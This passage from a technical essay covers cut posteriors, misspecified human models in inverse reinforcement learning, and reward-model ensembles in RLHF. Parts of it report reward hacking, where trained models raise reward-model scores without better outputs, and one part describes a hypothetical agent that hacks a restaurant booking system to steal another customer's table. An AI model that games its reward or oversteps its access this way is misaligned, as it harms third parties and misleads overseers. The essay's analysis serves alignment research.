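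They tested this on the regression with the wrong intercept, using 1,000 observations. In the harder version, the errors in the two modules were correlated and the outcomes had twice the variance specified in the model. Nominal 95% intervals from a normal approximation to the cut posterior covered their target 95% of the time for φ, 90% for θ and 84% for the sum φ + θ.

Their remedy, a *posterior bootstrap*, keeps the order of the two modules and replaces the posteriors with repeated optimisation.

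1. Give each observation a random weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Find the φ that maximises the weighted log-likelihood of the trusted module.
3. Holding that φ fixed, find the θ that maximises the weighted log-likelihood of the suspect module, with the same weights.
4. Repeat with new weights, and use the collected pairs as draws.

Reusing the weights preserves the correlation between the modules in the result. If the datasets are independent, the analyst draws fresh weights for the suspect module. Unlike bagging, this method doesn't compute a posterior for each resample, so it doesn't add the model's variance to the sampling variance. In the harder version of the regression, coverage was 95% for φ and 94% for both θ and the sum.

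The target in these figures is the pseudo-true slope of 1.5, not the actual slope of 1. The posterior bootstrap gives valid intervals for the value the two-step procedure would reach with unlimited data, but with 1,000 observations those intervals will almost never include the actual slope.

Pompe and colleagues recommend the posterior bootstrap to analysts who want that kind of coverage. They recommend the cut posterior for small samples, where large-sample theory provides little justification for the bootstrap. The papillomavirus study covers only 13 countries, so it counts as a small sample, and the posterior bootstrap gave wider intervals there than the cut posterior.

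## What a wrong model of human judgment does to inferred values

In an AI agent that learns from people, the suspect module is the model of human judgment. A cut can keep errors in this module from affecting the agent's other beliefs, but the agent still needs the module to infer what people want. The error in those inferred values depends on both the kind and the size of the module's mistake.

### From choices to a reward function

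*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a person's behaviour and infers a *reward function*, which gives a numerical value to each outcome. It usually assumes the *Boltzmann* (or softmax) rule, under which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q_R(s,a')}}$$

Here Q_R(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect under R after taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 5.

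Bayes' rule then works on reward functions as it does on any other unknown:

$$\pi(R\mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; \pi(R)\prod_i P(a_i\mid s_i,R)$$

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to a commuter valuing the train above the bus by 1 and valuing the bus above the train by 1. Each train journey multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers the train by e^β, and each bus journey divides them by e^β. Seven train journeys and three bus journeys give odds of e^{4β}, which is 55 to 1 if β is 1 but only 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.25.

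Many systems learn from people's judgments of a machine's behaviour instead of from demonstrations. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list three advantages: judging is easier than demonstrating, the evaluator doesn't have to be good at the task, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For a comparison of two outputs, the same rule applies with the outputs' values in place of Q, so learning from judgments still requires an assumed rule.

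### Nine days of putting off a task

Alice has nine days to write a paper. The effort of writing it lowers her utility by 1. Finishing it raises her utility by 2 if she cares about the paper and by 0 if she doesn't, minus 0.05 for each day of delay. She waits eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

The first model allows only noisy optimality. Alice either chooses reliably (β = 20) or at random (β = 0). The second model adds another possibility, that she chooses reliably but counts everything after today at 80% of its value. This is a simple form of *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present. Tomorrow's effort then feels like 0.8 instead of 1, so putting the work off always looks attractive until there is no tomorrow left. With equal prior probabilities throughout, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that Alice cares about the paper:

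| Observed so far | Noise only | Noise or discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Six days of waiting | 0.016 | 0.28 |
| Eight days of waiting | 0.004 | 0.27 |
| Work on the ninth day | 0.50 | 0.997 |

Under the first model, a reliable person who cares would probably start at once, because waiting only makes her worse off, so each day she waits counts as evidence that she doesn't care. When she then does the work, her behaviour fits neither a reliable person who cares nor a reliable person who doesn't. The model assigns 99% probability to random behaviour, which carries no information about what she wants, so the posterior on whether she cares returns to the prior. Under the second model, the same nine days of behaviour are strong evidence that she cares.

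After Alice has waited for six days, both models give a probability of about 98% that she will wait again on the seventh, even though the probability that she cares is about 18 times as high under one model as under the other. Scoring the forecasts would not have exposed the mistake until the last day.

The second model succeeds because it includes the right explanation. If Alice had been waiting for a colleague's data, this model could also have failed.

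### A hidden variable with a familiar name

Steinhardt warns that calling a hidden variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one. In his example, a model infers consumers' preferences from the drinks they buy, but the data omit the outside temperature, and people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The model can still fit the purchases while inferring the wrong preferences. It may attribute the effect of temperature to a recorded variable that correlates with warm weather, or it may move the inferred values of the drinks closer together so that noise can explain the variation.

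Steinhardt suggests judging a hidden variable by its predictions across many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. This would help with Alice, because if the deadline were three days away instead of nine, someone who didn't care would still never write the paper, while a discounter who cared would write it on the third day. He acknowledges that it is less clear how to train a model this way, because the data usually don't include situations that didn't happen.

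Even then, accurate prediction may not be enough to determine what a person values. A smoker who values smoking and one who wishes to stop but can't might buy the same number of cigarettes at every price. Treating only the first as wanting to smoke requires a judgment about what counts as a value, which isn't in the purchase records.

### Which errors each rule tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors inference based on the common rules can tolerate, given unlimited data. Besides the Boltzmann rule, they consider perfect optimality and *maximal causal entropy*, under which people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward function to have the same best behaviour as the true one, and their stronger standard requires both functions to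 rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

| Assumed rule | Errors tolerated, weaker standard | Errors tolerated, stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the ranking is ambiguous even without errors |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action stays possible and the best stays the most likely | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

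The Boltzmann rule therefore works fairly well for people who are noisy in some unusual way, but not for people whose most likely action is a mistake. Alice is an example, since on each of the first eight days she would have done better to start. Pedestrians who avoid a safe footbridge out of habit are another.

A wrong β changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their order, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities the same. But it can determine what the delivery robot believes about the bridge, because the robot also uses the pedestrians' choices as evidence of whether the bridge is safe. Suppose that crossing is better than the detour by 1 if the bridge is safe and worse by 1 if it isn't. Each detour then multiplies the odds that the bridge is unsafe by e^β, by the same arithmetic as for the commuter. Twenty detours multiply the odds by about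 5 × 10⁸ if the robot assumes β = 1, but only by about 7 if it assumes β = 0.1.

None of the three rules is robust to wrong assumptions about how the environment responds to actions, or to a wrong *discount factor*, the number by which people multiply a reward for each step they wait.

It is hard to avoid a wrong behavioural rule by learning it from the same behaviour as the rewards, because someone who always picks the best option under a reward function R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option under −R. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because some of the degenerate solutions are also simple. Skalse and Abate expect every behavioural rule to be wrong to some degree outside very narrow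 domains.

### How much damage a small error does

If every rule is somewhat wrong, it matters whether a small error in the rule causes only a small error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

The discouraging theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset and any assumed rule of human behaviour, there is a possible human whose behaviour is as close to the rule as desired, measured by relative entropy, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The observed actions are even the ones this human is most likely to take.

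In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, except that when θ is almost 0, the probability density in a tiny interval around one particular number is a billion times higher. If that number is 1 and the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person picks from the interval less than once in a thousand tries, and the relative entropy between the real and assumed behaviour is only about 0.01. But if the one recorded choice falls inside the interval, the learner infers that θ is close to 1 when it is really close to 0. The theorem therefore shows that such an error is possible, not that it is typical. Hong and colleagues also consider the construction unlikely in practice.

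The encouraging theorem assumes *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that as θ moves away from its best-fitting value, the fit gets worse at an increasing rate. Let p be the person's actual behaviour, q_θ the assumed rule, θ₀ the true value and θ̂ the inferred one. With unlimited data, θ̂ minimises D(p‖q_θ), and log-concavity with constant c makes this misfit rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the minimum. So

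$$\frac{c}{2}(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^2 \;\le\; D(p\,\|\,q_{\theta_0})-D(p\,\|\,q_{\hat\theta}) \;\le\; D(p\,\|\,q_{\theta_0})$$

The squared error is at most 2/c times the relative entropy between the real behaviour and the assumed rule. Improving the rule therefore always tightens the bound, but because the bound is on the squared error, halving the relative entropy lowers the limit on the error itself by only 29%.

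Log-concavity can fail in very simple problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so a person who goes up could have either a low θ or a high one.

They also bound the relative entropy for particular biases, such as an unusually low discount factor. That bound can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500.

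Their experiments are more informative. In simulated grids, a demonstrator could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated that chance, and others were too impatient. The learner had to infer the goal's value while assuming the demonstrator had neither bias. Its error grew less than proportionally with the difference between real and assumed behaviour, and small differences gave small errors.

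Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A neural network learned to imitate them, and the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from the network's play. The inferred position became more accurate as Hong and colleagues mixed more of the human-like behaviour into the assumed rule. But every step moved the rule directly towards the truth, so the test doesn't show what happens when researchers improve a rule in one respect and leave it wrong in another.

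Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and leave open whether log-concavity normally holds. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between reward functions. Doubling a reward function moves it a long way without changing which behaviour is optimal, and reversing a very weak preference reverses the optimal behaviour even though the function barely moves.

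No continuous rule linking rewards to behaviour, including Boltzmann's, guarantees that a small change in behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward, when error is measured by how reward functions rank behaviours. The problem arises when people are almost indifferent. Under Boltzmann's rule with β = 1, someone who prefers option A by 0.02 picks it 50.5% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.02 picks A 49.5% of the time, so a shift of one percentage point reverses the inferred preference. For someone who prefers A by 2, the same shift changes the inferred strength of preference by only about 0.1.

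Mistakes about preferences that seem weak can still matter, because β and the scale of the rewards can't be separated. A person who cares a great deal but chooses very noisily looks the same as one who hardly cares.

Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. The proof uses *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole sequence of moves, these additions cancel except for a starting term that no action can change, so behaviour doesn't reveal them. If the learner uses 0.99 for γ and the right value is 0.98, 0.01Φ(s′) is left over. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can be much larger than the real reward.

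This explains much of the apparent conflict with the experiments. Hong and colleagues' learner had only one unknown number to infer, so Φ could not be huge, as it can be when a learner considers every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true one is still included.

### Changing what people believe about the ground

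Most reward learning assumes that people know how the environment works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang used a randomised trial to measure how much people's feedback changes when their understanding of it changes but their goal stays the same.

The 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie on the far side of a grid full of holes. Everyone first saw pictures of both grassy and icy ground, and the researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the two. They told a random selection in each group that the ground was stable, and the rest that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave feedback in three ways, by choosing between two routes, dragging a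 planned route into a new shape, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. They never saw the elf move, so nothing in the game could correct their beliefs.

Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by whether it resembled good routes for slippery ground or for stable ground. They divided the effect of the instructions into a part that went through the slip ratings and a direct part. In standard deviations of the feedback score, the sizes were:

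| Pictures | Through slip ratings (95% interval) | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in both groups, and the slip ratings account for 56% of the shift with grass and 33% with ice. The three kinds of feedback did not differ significantly, so switching from comparisons to corrections is unlikely to solve the problem.

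The total effect is the most secure result because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. They didn't assign the slip ratings, so splitting the effect into its two parts also requires assuming that nothing else affects both ratings and feedback. The direct part may partly reflect participants doing what the instructions seemed to call for, although the wording described the ground and didn't recommend a route. It may also reflect beliefs that a single five-point rating doesn't capture. Misconceptions outside the laboratory are usually subtler than those produced by telling people that safe ground is dangerous.

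The trial collected feedback but didn't infer rewards from it. A learner that did would probably misread some detours. For example, a participant might send the elf six steps out of the way when the ground is stable. If the learner assumes the participant knows the ground is stable, it has to explain the detour as noise, or as a dislike of edges or short routes. If it infers a dislike of edges, it could then avoid them everywhere, including places where the participant would happily have used them.

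Pedestrians' choices near the footbridge likewise reflect both what they want and what they believe about the bridge. If those beliefs are false, using a rule that leaves them out will produce incorrect estimates of what the pedestrians want.

### Crediting people with the beliefs they had

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A user asks an AI agent to book a table at a full restaurant. The agent hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and approves. A learner that assumes the user knew everything that happened would conclude that the user approves of hacking.

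*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating an evaluator's approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. Each output is described by a list of features. The rating is the sum of the features the evaluator believes are present, each multiplied by its value to the evaluator, and the learner solves for these values.

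One example is computer code with a security flaw that the evaluator misses. Suppose the evaluator gives valid code 3 points and takes off 5 for a flaw, so a valid program with an unnoticed flaw gets 3. A learner that assumes the evaluator saw the flaw, and knows from other programs that validity is worth 3, infers that flaws don't lower the score. A learner that knows the evaluator missed the flaw avoids this mistake, but it still learns nothing about flaws from this rating, because a reward function that favours them would fit the rating just as well.

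Suppose the evaluator also rates a second program, notices its flaw, and gives it −2. The learner that models the evaluator's beliefs infers the correct value for a flaw, −5. The other learner has data on two programs with the same features but ratings of 3 and −2, so its least-squares estimate of that value is −2.5. The inference can therefore be correct even when evaluators make mistakes, as long as the learner models those mistakes correctly and the evaluators' beliefs vary enough to separate the features.

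The method needs a full list of the features that matter to the evaluator, a measure of how strongly each output has each feature, and a measure of how strongly the evaluator believes it does. Lang and Forré relax these requirements by proving that a more flexible model of the evaluator also works if it can represent everything in the true model and the ratings still determine a single answer. The extra flexibility can allow more reward functions to fit the ratings. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large pretrained AI model, but this is a hypothesis about what those features can represent.

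The learner can detect that the evaluator missed a security flaw only by finding the flaw itself. It therefore needs more accurate beliefs about the code than the evaluator has, and it can't get them by trusting the evaluator's ratings.

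## Discounting and resampling human feedback

Correcting for an evaluator's mistakes requires knowing roughly what they are. Without that knowledge, a learner can still give human judgments less weight, which resembles tempering. It can also train several models on the judgments, which resembles bagging, and see where the models disagree.

### Is a low β a form of tempering?

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe lowering β as a way to downweight unreliable judgments. They don't compare it with power posteriors, but the formulas allow the comparison. Tempering the Boltzmann probability of choosing option a with a power ζ, and multiplying β by ζ, give respectively

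$$\left(\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}\right)^{\zeta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{\zeta\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\zeta\beta Q(a')}}$$

Tempering the likelihood and lowering β give the same numerator. Both flatten the likelihood, and at ζ = 0 a choice has the same likelihood under every reward function, so the posterior equals the prior. In the earlier commuter example, the two candidates (train better by 1, bus better by 1) are mirror images, so their denominators are equal and cancel. Tempering and lowering β therefore give identical posteriors here.

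In general the denominators don't cancel. The one on the right makes the probabilities sum to one again, which is the rescaling that coarsening has to avoid. To see the effect, suppose the commuter takes the train on 73 days out of 100, and the strength of the preference can be any number, with a flat prior:

| Method | Inferred preference for the train | Distance from zero, in standard deviations |
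|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 4.4 |
| β = 1, power ζ = 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 1.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 9.9 ± 2.3 | 4.4 |

Tempering widens the posterior around the same centre, whereas dividing β by ten multiplies both the estimate and its standard deviation by ten. The posterior probability that the commuter prefers the train therefore stays the same. Lowering β reduces this certainty only if something else, such as the prior, limits how large the rewards can be.

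An advantage of the rescaling is that a learner can infer β, unlike ζ, from the same data as the rewards. With β = 0, a choice between two options has probability one half, rather than the 1 that ζ = 0 would give, so consistent choices are evidence for a higher β.

The similarity also breaks down as data accumulate, because a fixed β doesn't cap the effective sample size. With β = 0.1, 20 detours around the footbridge give odds of about 7 to 1 that it is unsafe, but 200 detours give odds of about 500 million to 1. A coarsened posterior with β = 1 and α = 2 would never exceed 7.4 to 1. To match that limit, β would have to shrink as the number of pedestrians grows.

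### A robot that doubts corrections it can't explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses inferred values of β to detect a misspecified model. In the paper, a robot arm carries a cup across a table. It scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table, and learns the weights θ from people. But people may care about a feature that isn't on the robot's list.

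The robot updates a joint belief about θ and β. If some θ explains a person's input well, the posterior favours that θ with a high β. If none does, the posterior favours low values of β, where the input carries little information and the belief about θ stays close to the prior. Since doubling θ and halving β leaves the likelihood unchanged, the method fixes the length of θ at 1. This also limits the size of the rewards, which the commuter example did not do.

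They first tested the idea on demonstrations from 12 people. When the goal was to keep the cup away from a laptop, a feature the robot knew, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When the goal was to keep the cup away from the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, its belief spread almost evenly over all objectives at the lowest values of β.

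Changing the starting position exposed a weakness, because some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop.

For physical corrections, the robot has to respond while it is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. When someone pushes the arm, the robot works out how the push changes the features it knows, then finds the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. Its estimate of β is

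$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where u is the actual push, u* the gentlest one, k the number of dimensions of the push and λ the assumed cost of effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so it gives a high β̂. A push that is mostly sideways wastes effort as far as the known features go, which suggests that the person wants something else. If a push has strength 5, β̂ is 16 times as high when 4.9 would have been enough as when 3 would have been.

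The robot then converts β̂ into a probability w that its features explain the push, using recorded pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. The update is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - \eta\,w\,(f_{\text{corrected}} - f_{\text{planned}})$$

where f is the list of feature values and η the step size. Earlier methods set w to 1 for every push. Here a push that the robot can't explain has a w near zero and barely changes θ.

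In the user study, 12 new participants each corrected the robot with both methods. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. Its feature list included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. The researchers measured regret, how far the estimate of θ moved during learning, and the gap in feature values between the robot's path and the one participants were supposed to teach.

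| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot did not know the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.999) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Wandering of θ | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

The method also had a significant effect on regret across all tasks (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058). In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. The robot still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright without a feature for it, but it avoided drawing false conclusions about the cup's height.

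These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the recorded pushes used to set w included corrections to the same two features. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that one can't tell from a low β whether the list of features or the Boltzmann rule is wrong, and that a richer set of objectives may always contain one that fits a wrong input.

For the delivery robot, inferring β would make matters worse. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to pedestrians who choose at random (β = 0) and pedestrians who choose very reliably (β = 5), then sees 20 detours and no crossings. Random choice would produce that record about one time in a million, while reliable people facing an unsafe bridge would produce it 87% of the time. Because a shared habit produces choices as consistent as those of reliable judgment, the robot infers a high β, and the odds that the bridge is unsafe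 reach about 900,000 to 1.

### Measuring how reliable people are

Another way to set β is to measure it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tell people which reward function to pursue, collect their feedback, and choose the β that makes this feedback most likely. They do this separately for each type of feedback, since people may be much better at comparing two routes than at demonstrating one.

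They also explain why too high a β does more harm than too low a one. Suppose a person chooses an option that is worse than the best one by Δ under the true reward function. Then

$$P(\text{choice}\mid \text{true reward}) \;\le\; e^{-\beta\Delta}$$

so the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that costs 2, the bound is 0.14 with β = 1 and 0.00005 with β = 5. Meanwhile, the likelihood of a reward function that makes the mistake look like the best choice rises towards 1. If people never err, the true reward function fits at least as well as any other whatever β is, so a low β costs little except confidence. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

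In simulated grid worlds, a fitted β gave much lower regret than the default of 1 when people were noisier than the default assumes. It also helped with two systematic biases, short-sightedness and a focus on the most intense moments. It did not help with optimism, where people overestimate the chance of good outcomes. When optimism was strong, no reward function came close to reproducing the behaviour under the Boltzmann rule. When short-sightedness was extreme, the fit was good, but many reward functions fitted about equally well, so the learner couldn't tell which was right.

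The results of a study with seven people matched the simulations. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which were difficult because the controls were slippery, but made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The method depends on people pursuing an assigned goal as reliably as their own, which is hard to check outside a laboratory.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the advice to err toward a low β when data are scarce. With few demonstrations, its algorithm learned best when β was set for a less reliable expert than the real one. The advantage depended on the amount of data, as one would expect if a low β mainly strengthens the prior.

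### A separate β for every judgment

Newer work uses a separate β for each judgment, rather than one per person or feedback type. Horter and colleagues trained language models on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, such as anchoring on a first impression. They simulated biased raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Before this training, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time on the larger of their two datasets.

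After training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, it did so only about 1.7% of the time. Using a random β for each comparison gave roughly the same result. A common β rescales the rewards without changing their order, so the biased majority still decides which answer scores higher.

Their remedy uses a second language model to estimate how likely each chosen answer is to reflect a bias, and lowers β for the suspicious ones. Accuracy rose to 67.6%. If a question has three biased labels and one unbiased label, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if the unbiased label's β exceeds the sum of the other three. This happens, for example, when β is 0.2 for each biased label, or 0.6 in total, and 0.9 for the unbiased one.

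The improvement comes from the second model's ability to detect cognitive biases. For the 21 types of bias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the share rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the second model where its judgments were consistently reversed.

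*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) extends the approach of Bobu and colleagues from discounting doubtful input to asking about it. The robot identifies features that people handled inconsistently in demonstrations, discards what it had inferred about those features, and asks people to compare pairs of paths that differ in them. It also explains to people which features to attend to, and its model of their answers sets β to zero for all the others. In simulation, starting from the revised belief improved learning by up to 30.8% over standard preference queries when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both the revised belief and the explanations helped.

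The robot still needs a list of candidate features. Because it looks for inconsistency, a feature that everyone handles wrongly in the same way will appear well taught.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of chatbots often use human ratings to train a *reward model*, a neural network that gives higher scores to the outputs raters preferred. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring outputs. *Reward hacking* occurs when the scores rise but the quality of the outputs doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model.

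A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. This resembles bagging, but the models usually aren't trained on bootstrap samples. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, changing only the random seed. Disagreement among these models therefore reflects randomness in training, whereas the spread of a bagged posterior also reflects which ratings happened to be in the dataset.

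Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human raters and flipped 25% of its labels at random. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of five reward models improved the true score by up to about 75% over single models. With the flipped labels, averaging the five scores still led to some reward hacking, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented it. Random flips are an easy test for ensembles because they have no pattern that all five models could learn.

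In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times for every task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used these reward models, singly and in ensembles, to pick the best of several candidates, and compared the winner with an ordinary output of the same system. A larger reward model preferred the winner 85.3% of the time when a single model had picked it, 87.3% when the picking ensemble's members shared a pretrained model, and 90% when its members were pretrained separately.

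Even the most varied ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, and those from models trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Every reward model gave these changes higher scores, so there was no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that training pushed the outputs far from anything the raters had seen, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

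### Agreement without accuracy

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose J judges score an answer, and judge j's error is c + u_j, where c is common to all of them and u_j belongs to that judge alone. If these parts are independent, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

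The second formula does not contain the common error c. With four judges and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is therefore 0.75 whether or not the judges share an error, but the variance of their average error is 0.25 if they share none and 9.25 if Var(c) is 9.

A more refined measure of disagreement between judges wouldn't help, because nothing computed from the scores alone can distinguish a good answer from one that all the judges overrate. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

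Searching for high scores makes the judges' common error more harmful. If the errors are roughly normal and the average score has error variance v, the highest score among K candidates overstates that candidate's quality by at most about √(2v log K) on average. With 32 candidates and a variance of 1 for both the common error and each judge's own error, this bound is 3.7 for one judge, 2.9 for four and 2.6 for an unlimited number.

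*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging reward models reduces reward hacking, but by Afrin and Shihab's formula, averaging can remove only the part of the error specific to each judge. Their measurements suggest that this part can be small, since four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At that level of correlation, adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the equivalent number above 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose mistakes look like errors that all the judges share.

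On school mathematics problems, where the right answer is known, an ensemble of five judges overstated quality by 0.107 less than a single judge did, on the study's scale, and raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It still selected a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores did reliably better than a plain average at finding correct answers.

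Training against an ensemble can fail in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on training without correct answers, a language model learned from the combined verdicts of several AI evaluators. Its accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

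Resampling the ratings, as true bagging would, has the same limit. Suppose 1,000 people compare a correct answer with a longer, wrong one. If 505 prefer the wrong one, more than a third of bootstrap resamples will favour the correct one, and a bagged learner will rightly remain unsure. If 600 prefer the wrong one because its length impresses them, fewer than one resample in a billion will favour the correct one. A lower β would not reverse this preference either. Bagging and a low β can therefore keep a learner unsure when judgments are noisy or evenly divided, but the learner needs other evidence to detect a bias that most raters share. The delivery robot's strain gauges could supply that evidence, as long as the pedestrians' detours don't outweigh it.

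## Keeping a model of human judgment out of the world model

A cut would prevent the detours from outweighing the gauges. The trusted module is the agent's world model, with parameter φ and instrument data Z. The suspect module is the model of human judgment, with data Y (choices, ratings, statements) and a parameter θ that covers both what people want and how they err. The agent learns φ from Z alone, then uses φ to interpret Y.

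### Explaining a mistake by changing the facts

Suppose that, given the gauge readings, the probability that the bridge is unsafe is 0.001. The robot's human model assumes that pedestrians either want the shortest safe route or like the detour for its own sake. In the model, they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and the route that suits them is better by 1, so they take it 73% of the time. The robot then sees 20 detours and no crossings. As before, the bridge is safe and the pedestrians avoid it out of habit, which the human model leaves out.

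The result depends on how likely the robot initially thinks it is that pedestrians like the detour:

| Prior probability of liking the detour | Bridge unsafe, standard | Bridge unsafe, cut | Like the detour, standard | Like the detour, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

The human model in the second row is overconfident. It almost rules out a taste for detours, so the standard posterior overrides the gauges and attributes the pedestrians' behaviour to danger on the bridge. The model in the first row leaves more room for that taste and achieves much of what the cut would, although the bridge still looks about 90 times as dangerous as the gauges alone would suggest.

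The cut keeps the robot right about the bridge in both rows. It also leaves the robot nearly certain that people enjoy the detour, which is false.

### Freezing the dynamics first

Inverse reinforcement learning already has both modules, so it can be used to test the design. The world model is the environment's dynamics, the probabilities that an action in a given state leads to each next state. Z is the record of what happened after each action, Y is the expert's choice of actions, and θ is the reward function. *Two-stage* methods estimate the dynamics from Z, freeze them, and then infer the rewards from Y. This is a plug-in cut, since the second stage treats the estimated dynamics as exact. *Joint* methods estimate the dynamics and rewards together, so the expert's choices can also affect the estimated dynamics.

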